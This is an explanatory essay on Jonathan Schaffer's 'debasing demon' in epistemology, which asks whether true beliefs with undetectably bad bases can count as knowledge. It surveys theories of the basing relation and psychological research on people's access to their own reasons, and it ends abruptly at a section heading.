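# The Debasing Demon: Can There Be Knowledge When a Belief's Basis Is Secretly Bad?

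## What is a debased belief, and how does it differ from a false one?

The debasing demon is a thought experiment in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. In *The debasing demon*, Jonathan Schaffer (2010) imagined a powerful being who leaves people's beliefs true but makes them hold those beliefs on bad grounds, such as a blind guess, while the grounds seem good to them. Sceptics had long used demons, dreams and brains in vats to ask whether anyone knows anything about the surrounding world. In most of those stories the victim's beliefs are false, whereas Schaffer's victim can be right about everything. Philosophers have argued since 2010 over whether such a victim is possible, and whether the mere possibility would undermine knowledge.

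Anna and Ben each hold their hands out in good light, and each correctly believes "I have hands". Anna believes it because she sees her hands. Ben sees his hands just as clearly, but his belief comes from a guess, and what he sees plays no part in producing it. The guess feels to him like seeing, so if asked why he thinks he has hands, he will sincerely answer that he is looking at them.

Ben's belief is debased. The *basis* of a belief is the reason or cause on which a person actually holds it, rather than a reason the person merely has or would cite. The *basing relation* is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it, though philosophers dispute what that link consists in. A *debased belief* seems to its holder to be well based, but its actual basis is unfit for knowledge. It may still be true. Earl Conee's *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015) gives wishful thinking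 and superstition as examples of such a basis. Cunningham, in *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism*, adds prejudice, fallacious reasoning and a poor survey of the evidence. People hold beliefs in these ways every day without a demon's involvement. The demon adds the power to make the fault undetectable from the inside, for any belief.

### Why a true belief can fall short of knowledge

G. E. Moore told a story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was. Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, uses the story to show that a sceptical scenario need not make the victim's belief false. The sleeping Duke believed truly that he was making a speech, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it, because he could have had the same dream at home in bed. Tana (2025), in *The Debasing Demon*, gives a modern version.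 A woman is unknowingly wired to a machine that replicates for her everything that happens in the real world around her. The machine's output leads her to believe that she has hands. She does have them, but she too seems not to know it.

Many epistemologists think the missing element is the connection between the belief and its grounds. According to Bondy and Carter's *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, the *basing requirement* is that a person who knows something must both have evidence for it and base her belief on that evidence. This requirement goes with a distinction between two kinds of justification. A person has *propositional justification* for a claim when she has good reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it for those reasons, or believes it at all. She has *doxastic justification* when she believes it on the basis of those reasons. A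 detective whose notebook contains conclusive evidence against the butler, but who suspects him only out of dislike for butlers, has only propositional justification, as does Ben, whose hands are in plain view.

Other conditions on knowledge concern how well a belief tracks the facts more than the person's reasons for holding it. *Reliability* is the tendency of a method or source to give true results in a stated range of conditions. A kitchen scale, for example, may be reliable between ten grams and two kilograms but useless for a pinch of saffron. A person can reason well even when her methods are unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes someone who has had all the same experiences as an ordinary person since birth and reasons in the same way, but whom a demon systematically deceives. Her methods consistently lead her to false beliefs,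 yet many people feel that she is no less reasonable than the ordinary person.

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time has a true belief that is unsafe, since a glance a few minutes later would have misled her. A belief is *sensitive* if its holder, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. Anna's belief is sensitive, because without hands she would have seen none. Ben's is not, because he would have guessed "hands" regardless. Whether Ben's belief is also unsafe is harder to decide, because it depends on how broadly one describes his method. People do not easily lose their hands, so this guess was in little danger of being wrong. But if his method is guessing in general, he could easily have guessed something false about another matter.

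A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification of a belief. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, concedes to the sceptic that however good a look one has had at something, further information could always defeat one's perceptual justification. Suppose someone sees a table that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The table may still be red, but its looking red no longer supports the belief that it is. Epistemologists call information of this kind an *undercutting* defeater. Ben would have one if he found out that his belief came from a guess, but he has no idea that it did.

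### The deceiver and the debaser

René Descartes, in the *Meditations* (1641), supposed that an all-powerful deceiver might be giving him experiences of a world that did not exist. The deceiver's victim may reason carefully from his experiences and still form false beliefs, because the experiences mislead him. Schaffer's demon instead corrupts the basis of a belief, and can leave both the world and the victim's experiences unchanged. The two failures are independent, since a person can hold a false belief on excellent grounds, as the victim of a perfect illusion arguably does, or a true belief on worthless grounds, as Ben does.

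Tana draws the distinction differently, treating Cartesian doubt as the kind of debasing doubt in which the debased beliefs are false. He argues that evidence from a dream or a simulation cannot support beliefs about the real world, so the deceiver's victim also lacks a proper basis for her beliefs. This will persuade only someone who already thinks that the victim's evidence is worse than an ordinary perceiver's. Anyone who thinks the two have the same reasons for their beliefs has to treat Cartesian doubt and debasing doubt as separate threats.

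Schaffer builds his scenario from three claims, which Bondy and Carter quote from his paper and which come to this:

1. Knowledge requires that a person produce the belief on a proper basis in the evidence.
2. Any belief can have an improper basis.
3. Whenever a belief arises on an improper basis, it can later seem to the person as if he had based it properly on the evidence.

The demon can bring about any belief on an improper basis, according to the second claim, and can then make it seem to the believer that he had proceeded as he should, according to the third. The first claim implies that the believer then lacks knowledge, even if his belief is true. Schaffer's example is the belief that he has hands. The demon might force it on him through a blind guess or wishful thinking, and leave him with the impression that he had based it on what he saw.

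The three claims imply that *each* belief, taken singly, could be debased. They do not by themselves imply that *all* of a person's beliefs could be debased together, just as the fact that each runner could win a race does not imply that all of them could. Schaffer's phrase, which Cunningham quotes, is "universal doubt", and he explains it as a threat to knowledge of any given proposition. The possibility that each belief, taken singly, is debased is enough to pose that threat. The three claims also do not imply that anyone's beliefs are in fact debased, or that anyone lacks knowledge. To conclude that people lack knowledge, a sceptic needs further premises, roughly that people cannot rule the demon out and that knowledge requires them to.

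### "I am thinking", and two plus three

Descartes's deceiver can deceive him only by giving him false beliefs, and cannot do so with "I am thinking" or "I exist." Descartes must think in order to be deceived, and must exist in order to think, so both beliefs are true whenever he considers them.

This defence does nothing against the debaser, who is content for the belief to be true. Suppose a man believes he is thinking because a fortune-teller told him so, or on a hunch. His belief could not have been false, but that guarantee comes from what he believes and plays no role in *why* he believes it. Anyone who entertains the thought "I am thinking" has an obvious reason to accept it, but they must also believe it for that reason, and Schaffer's second claim is that the demon can always put something else in its place.

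Arithmetic works in much the same way. Tana points out that Descartes' doubt about dreaming did not affect mathematics, but his all-powerful deceiver did. Later discussion has mostly confined sceptical scenarios to the external world, because two plus three is necessarily five, and no demon can make someone believe that falsely. A deceiver can at most get his victim to believe some other sum. Safety and sensitivity do not help much either, at least when applied to the single belief, since a belief that cannot be false could not easily have been false, however silly the method behind it. A pupil who gets five by rolling a die therefore passes the test. To see what is wrong, we have to look at the basis of his belief, or at the other answers the die might have given.

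Beebe's work supports Schaffer's claim that the demon can debase even beliefs in necessary truths. Beebe argues that a belief's necessary truth does not by itself put it beyond doubt. His example is belief in God, understood as a being who exists necessarily. If such a being exists, the belief could not be false. A Freudian can still ask whether the believer holds it out of wish fulfilment, and that question has the same force whether or not God exists.

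*Scepticism and Dreaming* (Wright 1991) gives the more detailed account. According to Wright, following a proof requires having the right thoughts in the right order and in the right causal relations. When a person sees that a line follows from earlier lines, her acceptance of it must come partly from her grasp of the features of those lines that make it follow. Wright then describes someone who understands each thought in a sophisticated proof but cannot follow the reasoning. Under hypnotic suggestion, he rehearses the whole proof with complete confidence and a strong sense of familiarity, but hypnosis carries him from one line to the next, not a grasp of the logic. Wright extends the point to principles so basic that nobody infers them from anything. Finding such a principle obvious counts as insight only if the conviction comes from a grasp of its content. If "two plus three is five" replaces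 the proof in the hypnosis case, the result is a debased belief about arithmetic, which is true but produced by hypnosis rather than understanding.

As Tana reports, Schaffer argues that a cautious person can't escape the demon by limiting herself to claims about how things appear to her, such as "I seem to see something red", because a belief about an appearance needs a proper basis like any other. Schaffer borrows the phrase "cognitive homelessness" from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to describe the result, which is that no part of a person's mind contains beliefs that are safe from the demon.

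Commentators disagree about whether a debased believer still has good reasons for his belief. Cunningham holds that he can still have decisive ones, because the demon removes doxastic justification but leaves propositional justification in place. Tana objects that if the demon systematically prevents the sight of a red table from ever serving as anyone's reason to believe that the table is red, it is no longer clear in what sense the person *has* that reason. This objection has some force against a demon who never lets up, but much less in a case like Ben's, where he could look again a minute later and this time believe because he sees. Even against the relentless demon, it needs the further premise that nothing counts as a person's reason unless she is able to base a belief on it. The dispute matters less for the question of knowledge, because a belief without doxastic justification fails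 the basing requirement whichever side is right.

### Access to one's own mind

Ben's situation is possible only if a person can be wrong about why he believes something. Many people will object that although someone can be wrong about whether a table is red, he surely can't be wrong about whether he believes it is red *because it looks red*. Schaffer replies, in a passage Bondy and Carter quote, that such certainty would require "infallible access to some of the mental transitions in my past".

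The word "past" matters because in Schaffer's version the belief arises first and the false impression of its origin comes later. He therefore need only assume that memory is fallible, which few would contest. Cunningham removes the delay, so the belief seems well formed to the person while he holds it. That version is more threatening because checking one's grounds on the spot would not expose the fault, but it also requires assuming that people can be wrong about what is currently sustaining their beliefs.

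In support, Tana appeals to Williamson's 2000 argument against *luminosity*. A condition is luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. Feeling cold seems as good a candidate as any. Williamson imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon, and who attends all morning to whether she feels cold. The morning can be divided into instants a thousandth of a second apart. If feeling cold is luminous, then at every instant when she feels cold, she knows it. But knowledge requires that her confidence not be on the verge of error. One instant later her feelings and her confidence are almost exactly the same, and if she no longer felt cold, practically the same confidence would be misplaced. So if she knows at one instant that she feels cold, she must still feel cold at the next. It follows that if she feels cold at any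 instant, she feels cold at the next one. Repeating this step from dawn leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, when she feels hot. Williamson concludes that feeling cold is not luminous, and that the same holds for nearly every condition a person can drift into and out of by small degrees.

A defender of luminosity can reject the second step, for instance by saying that confidence about one's own feelings fades exactly in step with the feelings themselves. Even if the argument works, it gives the debaser less than she needs. It shows that a person near a borderline can be in a state without being able to know it, whereas the demon requires a gross mistake, such as taking a guess for a belief based on sight. The error also runs in the other direction, since the woman in Williamson's story fails to recognise a condition she is in, while Ben wrongly thinks his belief is based on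 what he sees. The argument does remove the general assumption that the mind is transparent to its owner, but it supplies no example of debasement.

Wright's discussion comes closer to supplying one. He argues that no experience can reveal its own causal origin as part of its content, and the same holds for episodes of thought. A train of thought may include the idea that one step led to another, but that idea is just another thought in the train, not the causal connection itself. So if basing is even partly causal, a sound train of thought and a hypnotic imitation of it can feel exactly alike.

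Everyday psychology offers milder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes Frank, who explicitly believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but may still distrust feedback from women he works with. Suppose Frank dismisses a colleague's forecast because a woman made it, but thinks he doubts it because its data are thin. If the forecast is wrong, his belief that it is wrong is true but based on prejudice, and it seems to him a sober judgement. Tana thinks research on such biases has discredited the idea of privileged, infallible access to one's own mind. The research does count against infallibility. But this kind of bias affects only some of Frank's beliefs, and he could discover it by comparing how he treats forecasts from men and from women. The demon rules out such a check, which depends on some of his other beliefs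 being properly based.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Tana finds the closest precedent for Schaffer's demon in a brief, often neglected passage of Descartes' *Meditations* about a defective nature. Descartes considers there that his nature might make him go wrong even about what seems most evident to him. The fault would lie in the faculties with which he judges, so no one would need to feed him false experiences. Descartes still worried that such a nature would lead him into error, whereas Schaffer's demon leaves its victim with a faulty faculty but true beliefs.

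Wright gave the idea a precise form nineteen years before Schaffer. He defines *maundering* as a state in which a person's consciousness seems perfectly normal to her, however carefully she reflects, but the causal conditions for both perceiving and competent thinking are absent. Tana calls this Wright's "maundering demon". The hypnotised man with his proof is a partial example. Wright, however, wanted to refute scepticism. Tymoczko and Vogel, in their reply *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, explain that he takes the familiar argument that one might be dreaming and constructs a parallel argument, from maundering, for a wider doubt about both perception and reasoning. The parallel argument concludes that reasoning never gives anyone a warrant for believing anything new. But one of its premises is a claim about maundering that only reasoning could warrant, so the conclusion undermines the premise.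 Wright hoped to show that the dreaming argument fails too, because it rests on similar considerations. A sceptic who uses the debasing demon against all knowledge, including the products of reasoning, faces the same difficulty.

James Beebe's *bumbling demon* appeared in *Constraints on sceptical hypotheses* in July 2010, three months after Schaffer's paper. Beebe argues that sceptical challenges can reach a priori beliefs, those that do not depend on experience, even when the beliefs are necessarily true. Tana describes the bumbling demon as malicious but not very skilled, and by pure chance he makes his victims believe things on a *proper* basis. Tana holds that this ruins justification too, because the victims have a proper basis only by luck. If Tana is right, requiring a proper basis does not fully capture what Anna has and Ben lacks. Anna's belief rests on what she sees, and it is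 no accident that it does.

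## Can a belief have a bad basis that its holder cannot detect?

In Ben's story, a guess produces his belief about his hands while he sincerely credits his eyesight. Bondy and Carter deny that anything like this could happen. They argue that the debasing demon is impossible on any plausible account of what it takes for a belief to rest on a reason. Most of Schaffer's other critics accept that such a demon is possible and object only to using it to argue for scepticism. Earl Conee, in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted*, accepts that something could have debased our beliefs without introspection revealing it. To decide who is right, we need to look at theories of the basing relation, and then at how well people know their own reasons in practice.

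### Causal theories and the spilt tea

A reason for which someone believes something must help explain why she believes it, but something can help explain her belief without being a reason for which she holds it. Neta, in *Basing Is Conjuring*, describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog just as her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun does not trust Adede about dogs, but the remark makes her look, and she then recalls that hairless dogs that look like that are usually Chinese Cresteds. Adede's remark is part of *why* So-Hyun believes the dog is a Chinese Crested, but the reason *for which* she believes it is what she remembers about the breed.

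*Causal theories* of basing hold that a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. Some causal theorists count any reason that helped to bring the belief about. Others count whatever sustains the belief now, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares to a rope holding up a hanging plant. The two versions disagree about forgotten reasons. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia cannot remember how they learned it. Whatever taught them helped to cause the belief but no longer sustains it, so it counts as a basis only on the first version.

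Both versions need the phrase "in an appropriate way" because of *deviant causal chains*, routes from a reason to a belief that are too roundabout or accidental for the belief to be based on that reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. The belief rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

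John Turri proposed a repair in 2011. He argued that a person holds a belief for a given reason only if the reason's causing the belief manifests some of her *cognitive traits*, meaning her dispositions or habits of forming and keeping beliefs. Taking an experience at face value is one such trait, and drawing the conclusion of a simple argument is another. Turri compares this to a microwave oven, which manifests its power to heat things when it boils a cup of water in the normal way, but not when it malfunctions, throws sparks and starts a fire that boils the water. The man with the tea has a habit of noticing pain when he is in pain, and his last step manifests it, but no trait of his leads from seeing Sylvia to believing that his leg hurts.

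Kevin McCain (2012) deals with the same example without mentioning traits. He counts only *direct* causes as a belief's basis, meaning those whose removal would change the belief even if every other relevant event were held fixed. The man's pain directly causes his belief about his leg, but the sight of Sylvia does not. A drawback is that when someone reasons in several stages, her conclusion is based only on the premises of the last stage. McCain replies that the conclusion still depends on the earlier premises, though it is not based on them.

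### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer devised a case in 1971 to show that a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight murders, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves this, and sees that the proof is sound. But he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the proof alone could never have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

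Lehrer thinks the proof can still give the lawyer knowledge. If knowledge requires a good basis, the proof must be the basis of the lawyer's belief, even though it neither produced the belief nor sustains it. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing. When he clearly imagines that the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to call it justified.

People who side with Lehrer tend to favour a *doxastic* (belief-related) theory, on which the basis of a belief depends on what the person thinks of her reasons. In one version, believing that something is a good reason for a belief is enough to base the belief on it. In a weaker version, believing this is necessary but not sufficient. The lawyer recognises that his proof is a good reason for his belief, so on the stronger version the proof is his basis, regardless of what role the cards play.

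Another case in the Stanford entry is a problem for the stronger version. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and accepts whatever its leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel agrees. The stronger version then implies, absurdly, that his belief about what he had for breakfast now rests on his belief in God. Small children are a problem for the weaker version, because they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any notion of a good reason. So are adults who no longer know why they believe that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066.

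Marshall Swain tried to keep Lehrer's verdict within a broadly causal theory. He argues that if the cards had played no part, but the lawyer had still believed in his client's innocence and still had the proof, the proof would have caused the belief. For Swain, this is enough to make the proof a basis for the belief. Joseph Tolliver objects with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long each swing takes. If she had not measured the length but had still held both beliefs, her belief about the swing time could have supported her belief about the length. Swain's test therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on the swing time she calculated from it.

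The lawyer is close to being a victim of the debasing demon, since his belief is true and he has an excellent argument for it, but something worthless sustains it. If Goldman is right about him, understanding a good argument and being able to recite it is not enough to make it the basis of a belief, so the demon could debase the belief of someone who has such an argument. If Lehrer is right, it is much harder to debase the belief of anyone who has good evidence and recognises it as good.

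### The argument that the demon is impossible

Bondy and Carter set out three conditions that they think a debasing scenario must meet:

1. At some time, the demon causes a person to believe something on the basis of a bad reason.
2. Later, the demon makes the person think that his reason for believing it was a different and good one.
3. At that later time, the person still holds the belief only on the basis of the bad reason.

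The bad basis must be the only one, because someone who believes something for both a bad reason and a good one may still know it. Suppose that on Monday Carl believes he has hands only because a fortune-teller told him so. By Tuesday the demon has persuaded him that he believes it because he sees them, but the fortune-teller's word is still his only basis.

Both doxastic theories rule out this scenario because they imply that the last condition fails. On the stronger theory, Carl's belief on Tuesday that he has hands rests on what he sees, because he thinks that what he sees is a good reason to believe it. On the weaker theory, his belief does not rest on the fortune-teller's word, because by Tuesday he no longer regards it as a good reason.

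Bondy and Carter use Turri's repair against the causal theories. The fortune-teller's word sustains Carl's belief only because the demon has rigged things that way, so it manifests no cognitive trait of Carl's. The causal chain is deviant, like the one that began with Sylvia. If the basis of a belief lies in its history, the same reasoning applies to Monday, and Carl never believed on the basis of the fortune-teller's word. Adding Swain's test would not help the demon either. If the fortune-teller had been absent but Carl had still had the belief and the visual evidence, the evidence would have caused the belief, so the test makes the evidence its basis.

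The argument from Turri's theory is weaker than it looks, because a cognitive trait need not be a good one. If Carl has always been credulous about fortune-tellers, his belief on Monday manifests his credulity, just as boiling water manifests the oven's power to heat. The demon only has to send a fortune-teller to his door, let his trust in her work unconsciously, and give him a false idea of his reasons by Tuesday. McCain's theory is even less of an obstacle, because it doesn't mention traits. Carl's belief that he has hands is based on his belief about what the fortune-teller said as long as the latter directly causes the former and is enough to sustain it. All three conditions can then hold together.

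Swain's test, meanwhile, would count far too many people as believing for good reasons. If the detective had not disliked butlers but still had his suspicion and his notebook, the evidence in the notebook would very likely have caused the suspicion. The test would therefore make that evidence his basis, and he would no longer be an example of someone who has good reasons but fails to use them.

### Beliefs that rest on no reason

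Cunningham replies more simply that the demon doesn't need to give anyone a bad reason, because a belief can be debased without resting on any reason. Prejudice and wishful thinking cause beliefs, but people don't normally infer that something is true from their wish that it were. Ben's belief came from a guess, not from anything he took to support it. His case therefore meets neither Bondy and Carter's first condition nor their last, yet his belief is as badly grounded as Carl's.

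This reply also applies to the argument from Turri's theory. Suppose Bondy and Carter are right that a belief rigged by a demon manifests none of its holder's cognitive traits. That would show that the belief is not based on a bad reason, but not that it is based on a good one. If the belief still seems well based to the person, the demon has succeeded. As Cunningham points out, Bondy and Carter have in effect described another way for the demon to operate. The weaker doxastic theory does not rule out the demon either, since it too implies only that the victim's belief is not based on the bad reason.

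That leaves the stronger doxastic theory, on which the good reason becomes the basis of the victim's belief as soon as the victim judges it to be good. Cunningham thinks this theory needs an exception for self-deception. People who believe something out of prejudice often convince themselves that they have a sound argument for it. They may think the argument is decisive and be ready to defend it, even though it has nothing to do with why they hold the belief. If the theory makes an exception for them, it can make the same exception for the demon's victims.

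A defender of the doxastic theory could refuse. She could insist that anyone who sincerely appreciates a good argument has thereby taken account of it, as Lehrer's lawyer did, and that its failure to move him is a fact about his psychology with no bearing on his reasons. But she would have to say the same about every bigot who has a good argument available. Ezekiel's case shows that the theory needs some restriction anyway, and the most natural one is that a person's opinion of a reason must itself arise in a suitable way. Keith Allen Korcz's mixed theory, which lets a belief acquire its basis either causally or through an opinion about the reason, contains such a restriction. It requires that the reason and the belief both help to cause the person's opinion that the reason supports the belief. An opinion implanted directly by a demon would not meet that requirement.

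Tana instead thinks the debasing problem is about whether *any* basis can support a belief, so it arises even if nobody replaces a good reason with a bad one. This changes the question more than it answers Bondy and Carter's objection, which is about whether a particular scenario is possible. Cunningham answers that objection directly by describing a scenario that is possible.

### Can giving a reason make it the basis?

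Bondy and Carter take a more ambitious argument from Adam Leite, who holds that a person makes something her basis for a belief by sincerely declaring "this is why I believe it". On this view, giving a reason is more like delivering checkmate than like reporting that one has won a game of chess. Most philosophers instead assume that a person's basis is already settled before anyone asks her about it, so when she gives her reasons she is reporting a fact and may get it wrong. Leite calls this assumption the *spectatorial conception*.

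Leite holds that a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person sincerely declares it as her reason. Bondy and Carter need only half of this claim. If a sincere declaration is *necessary*, Carl's belief on Tuesday does not rest on the fortune-teller's word, because he no longer cites it. If a declaration is *sufficient*, his belief rests on his eyesight once he says so. They add that the sufficient condition alone still allows small children and animals to believe things for reasons, since it leaves open what determines a belief's basis when nobody declares one.

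The first of their two arguments for this picture is that a person who states her reasons takes a stand that others may criticise, whereas someone who merely offers a hypothesis about her own psychology does not. It would be very odd to say "this is the reason I believe it, and it's a terrible reason." But a person can commit herself to defending a reason and still be wrong that it is why she holds the belief. Gilbert Harman, whose 1970 paper did much to establish the spectatorial view, doubted that anyone can fully identify her own reasons.

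Bondy and Carter's other argument concerns two men who hold the same beliefs but learned them in a different order. One has heard more recently about a series of burglaries. When he is told that a crime has just taken place, he is more likely to conclude that it was a burglary, and to do so because of what he heard. Bondy and Carter think the justifications each man is inclined to offer best explain this. A simpler explanation is that the news is fresher in the first man's memory, which affects both what he concludes and what he would say if asked why.

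Cunningham is more sympathetic to Leite, and later uses a version of Leite's view in his own argument for scepticism, but he denies that the view excludes the demon. He starts with an example from Christopher Peacocke. A woman judges that undergraduate degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own. She has excellent reasons for saying so, and she says it because of them. Yet when she hires people or writes recommendations, she consistently treats foreign degrees as inferior. Peacocke concludes that she does not really believe what she judges.

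If reasoning to a conclusion always made a person believe it for the reasons given, this woman would believe that the degrees are equal. To avoid that result, Cunningham suggests, Leite's followers should distinguish genuine inferences from *merely apparent inferences*. In a genuine inference, a person moves from a reason to a conclusion and thereby believes the conclusion for that reason. In a merely apparent one, she seems to herself to be doing this, but the episode has no effect on what she believes or why. A person cannot tell the two apart by introspection. The demon's victim might therefore run through a good argument for something he already believes without the argument having any effect on why he believes it.

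As Cunningham acknowledges, the woman in Peacocke's example lacks the belief that her reasoning seems to support, whereas the demon's victim has it. Her case shows that sincere reasoning can fail to produce a belief, but it does not by itself show that someone can sincerely argue for a belief they hold on other grounds. Wright's hypnotised man, who confidently rehearses a proof without grasping its logic, is a better example of that.

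One might also object that the distinction is too convenient, since it simply exempts the inferences that fail to settle a belief's basis. Cunningham answers that everyone already recognises the difference between weighing the evidence and paying lip service to it. That seems to me enough for his purposes. Bondy and Carter claim that the demon is *impossible*, so he only needs to show that an attractive version of Leite's view leaves room for it.

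Bondy and Carter come close to granting this in a footnote, where they imagine a demon that can also make someone wrongly think he is sincerely declaring a reason. They reply that genuine declarations would still determine the basis of a belief, even if people could not always recognise them, and that Schaffer did not give his demon this power. But a sceptic can add it. Bondy and Carter have then excluded only one way of debasing a belief, and a slightly different demon can use another.

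Neta's theory may offer them more help, but that help is limited. He holds that a person bases a belief on a reason by mentally picking out the link between them *as* a justifying link, and that the link exists because she picks it out. He compares this to an official who makes two people husband and wife by pronouncing them so. Neta concludes that people have privileged access to this link, and that false beliefs about it cannot be fully justified. But he allows that a person may be mistaken about *which* reason her belief is linked to, just as someone can see how far apart two objects are without knowing what they are. His theory also covers only beliefs held for reasons, so it does not apply to Ben's guess.

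### What people say about their own choices

There is evidence that people actually make mistakes about why they hold a belief. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one study, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People favoured the pairs towards the right, and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

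Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by drawing on common ideas about why people usually make such choices. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard a situation described tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), challenged the reading of the stocking study. People probably examined the stockings from left to right and kept a newer pair whenever it seemed no worse than the best so far. If so, position affected only the order in which they looked, and they may have been right to deny that it affected the decision itself. This is a fair objection to the claim that the shoppers were wrong about position, but it does less to support the explanations they gave, because anyone who cited the better quality of the chosen pair relied on a difference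 that did not exist.

So-Hyun's case suggests how the order of the stockings could have been a reason *why* a shopper judged the last pair the best without being a reason *for which* she did. Her judgement would then, like Ben's, have a cause but no good reason. It would also be false, since no pair was better than the others. The study therefore shows that a judgement can seem better grounded than it is, but it doesn't provide an example of what Schaffer's demon produces, which is a true belief with a bad basis.

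In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not picked, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including suspicions they voiced later raised the figure to no more than about 26 per cent. Some participants justified their choice with details, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen did not have.

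A person who cites earrings that were missing from the face she chose cannot be reporting why she chose it. But her original choice may have been well grounded. She may have liked the first face for its smile, forgotten this, and begun to like the second one when she found it in her hand. The experiment therefore supports Schaffer's claim that people can be given a false impression of their reasons after the event, but offers much less support for the claim that their reasons were bad to begin with.

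Later work extended the finding to moral opinions, which are closer to beliefs than tastes in faces are. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), gave 160 people a trick questionnaire that reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but had an interviewer guide some participants through a careful description of how they had made their choice. These participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. Many of the original errors thus came from inattention, and people could correct them with help, whereas such help is not supposed to work for the demon's victim.

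### Hiring and implicit bias

The hiring experiments in Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) come closer to showing a belief with a bad basis. In one, participants considered a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or formally educated. They rated the men's and women's qualities similarly, but changed their view of what the job required, tending to give more weight to whichever credentials the man had. In another experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked some participants to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared among them.

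Suppose one of these participants concludes that the male applicant is better qualified because he has more education. He may be better qualified, and education may matter in a police chief. But if she would have praised street sense had he been the streetwise one, her belief is based more on his sex than on his education, even though she will sincerely cite education. Her belief then has all the elements of a debased belief, though no demon caused it.

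The case also seems to raise a problem for Leite's view. If sincerely declaring a reason makes it the basis of a belief, then education is the basis of her belief, and she isn't wrong about anything. A defender could reply that her reason is genuine and that the fault lies in how she came to adopt it. But the reason seems to have been picked to fit a conclusion she had already reached, and that is what we want to criticise when we call her judgement biased.

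However, the experiment compares groups, so it does not show which individuals would have changed their criteria. It also does not show that everyone who changed them was unaware of doing so. Some may have known that they preferred a man and given a respectable reason to avoid embarrassment. They would have been lying, whereas the demon's victims are sincere. To show that people are unaware of their bias, researchers must first rule out prejudice that people know they have but won't admit to.

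Janvid (2024), in *The Debasing Demon Resurrected*, defends Schaffer by comparing the demon to implicit bias, using an example about the decolonisation of knowledge. According to Tana, Janvid objects that the doxastic reply to Schaffer assumes introspection is infallible, and uses implicit bias to argue against that assumption. If prejudice can guide what someone believes while she sincerely credits the evidence, she can be wrong about her reasons. This is a stronger argument against the doxastic theory than an appeal to demons, because most people already think that implicit bias happens.

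How much pressure implicit bias creates depends on what it is. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) describes implicit biases as attitudes, stereotypes and identities that operate "without full conscious awareness or conscious control". Because of the "or", this description includes the bias of someone who knows that a prejudice affects her judgement but cannot stop it. The basis of her belief is not hidden from her. Only a bias that escapes her awareness resembles the demon, and she may still be partly aware of a bias that operates without "full conscious awareness".

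Bias also leaves traces, which the demon need not do. It pushes judgements in one direction, so it tends to produce errors as well as lucky successes. A researcher can find this pattern by changing the name on an application, much as Frank could detect his own bias by comparing forecasts.

The evidence from people therefore supports local and partial debasement, in which people are sometimes influenced by things they would not cite, and sincerely cite things that did not influence them. It gives little support to Schaffer's claim that *any* belief can have an improper basis. Judgements about identical stockings or unfamiliar job applicants are easy to sway, but nothing in these studies suggests that a shop display could do the same to someone's belief that two plus three is five. Nor could such studies show that all of our beliefs are debased at once, since Johansson and his colleagues could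 establish that a participant was holding the wrong photograph only because they had kept proper track of which one she chose. A sceptic will answer that the argument requires only that the demon be possible, not that it be actual or likely.

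## Does the mere possibility of debasement show that nobody knows anything?

Schaffer's three claims do not by themselves show that Anna fails to know she has hands. Conee notes in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* that Schaffer did not assess how strong a case for scepticism his demon provides. Other philosophers have since tried to supply the missing premises, though several did so only to reject those premises.

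### Why the familiar sceptical argument does not carry over

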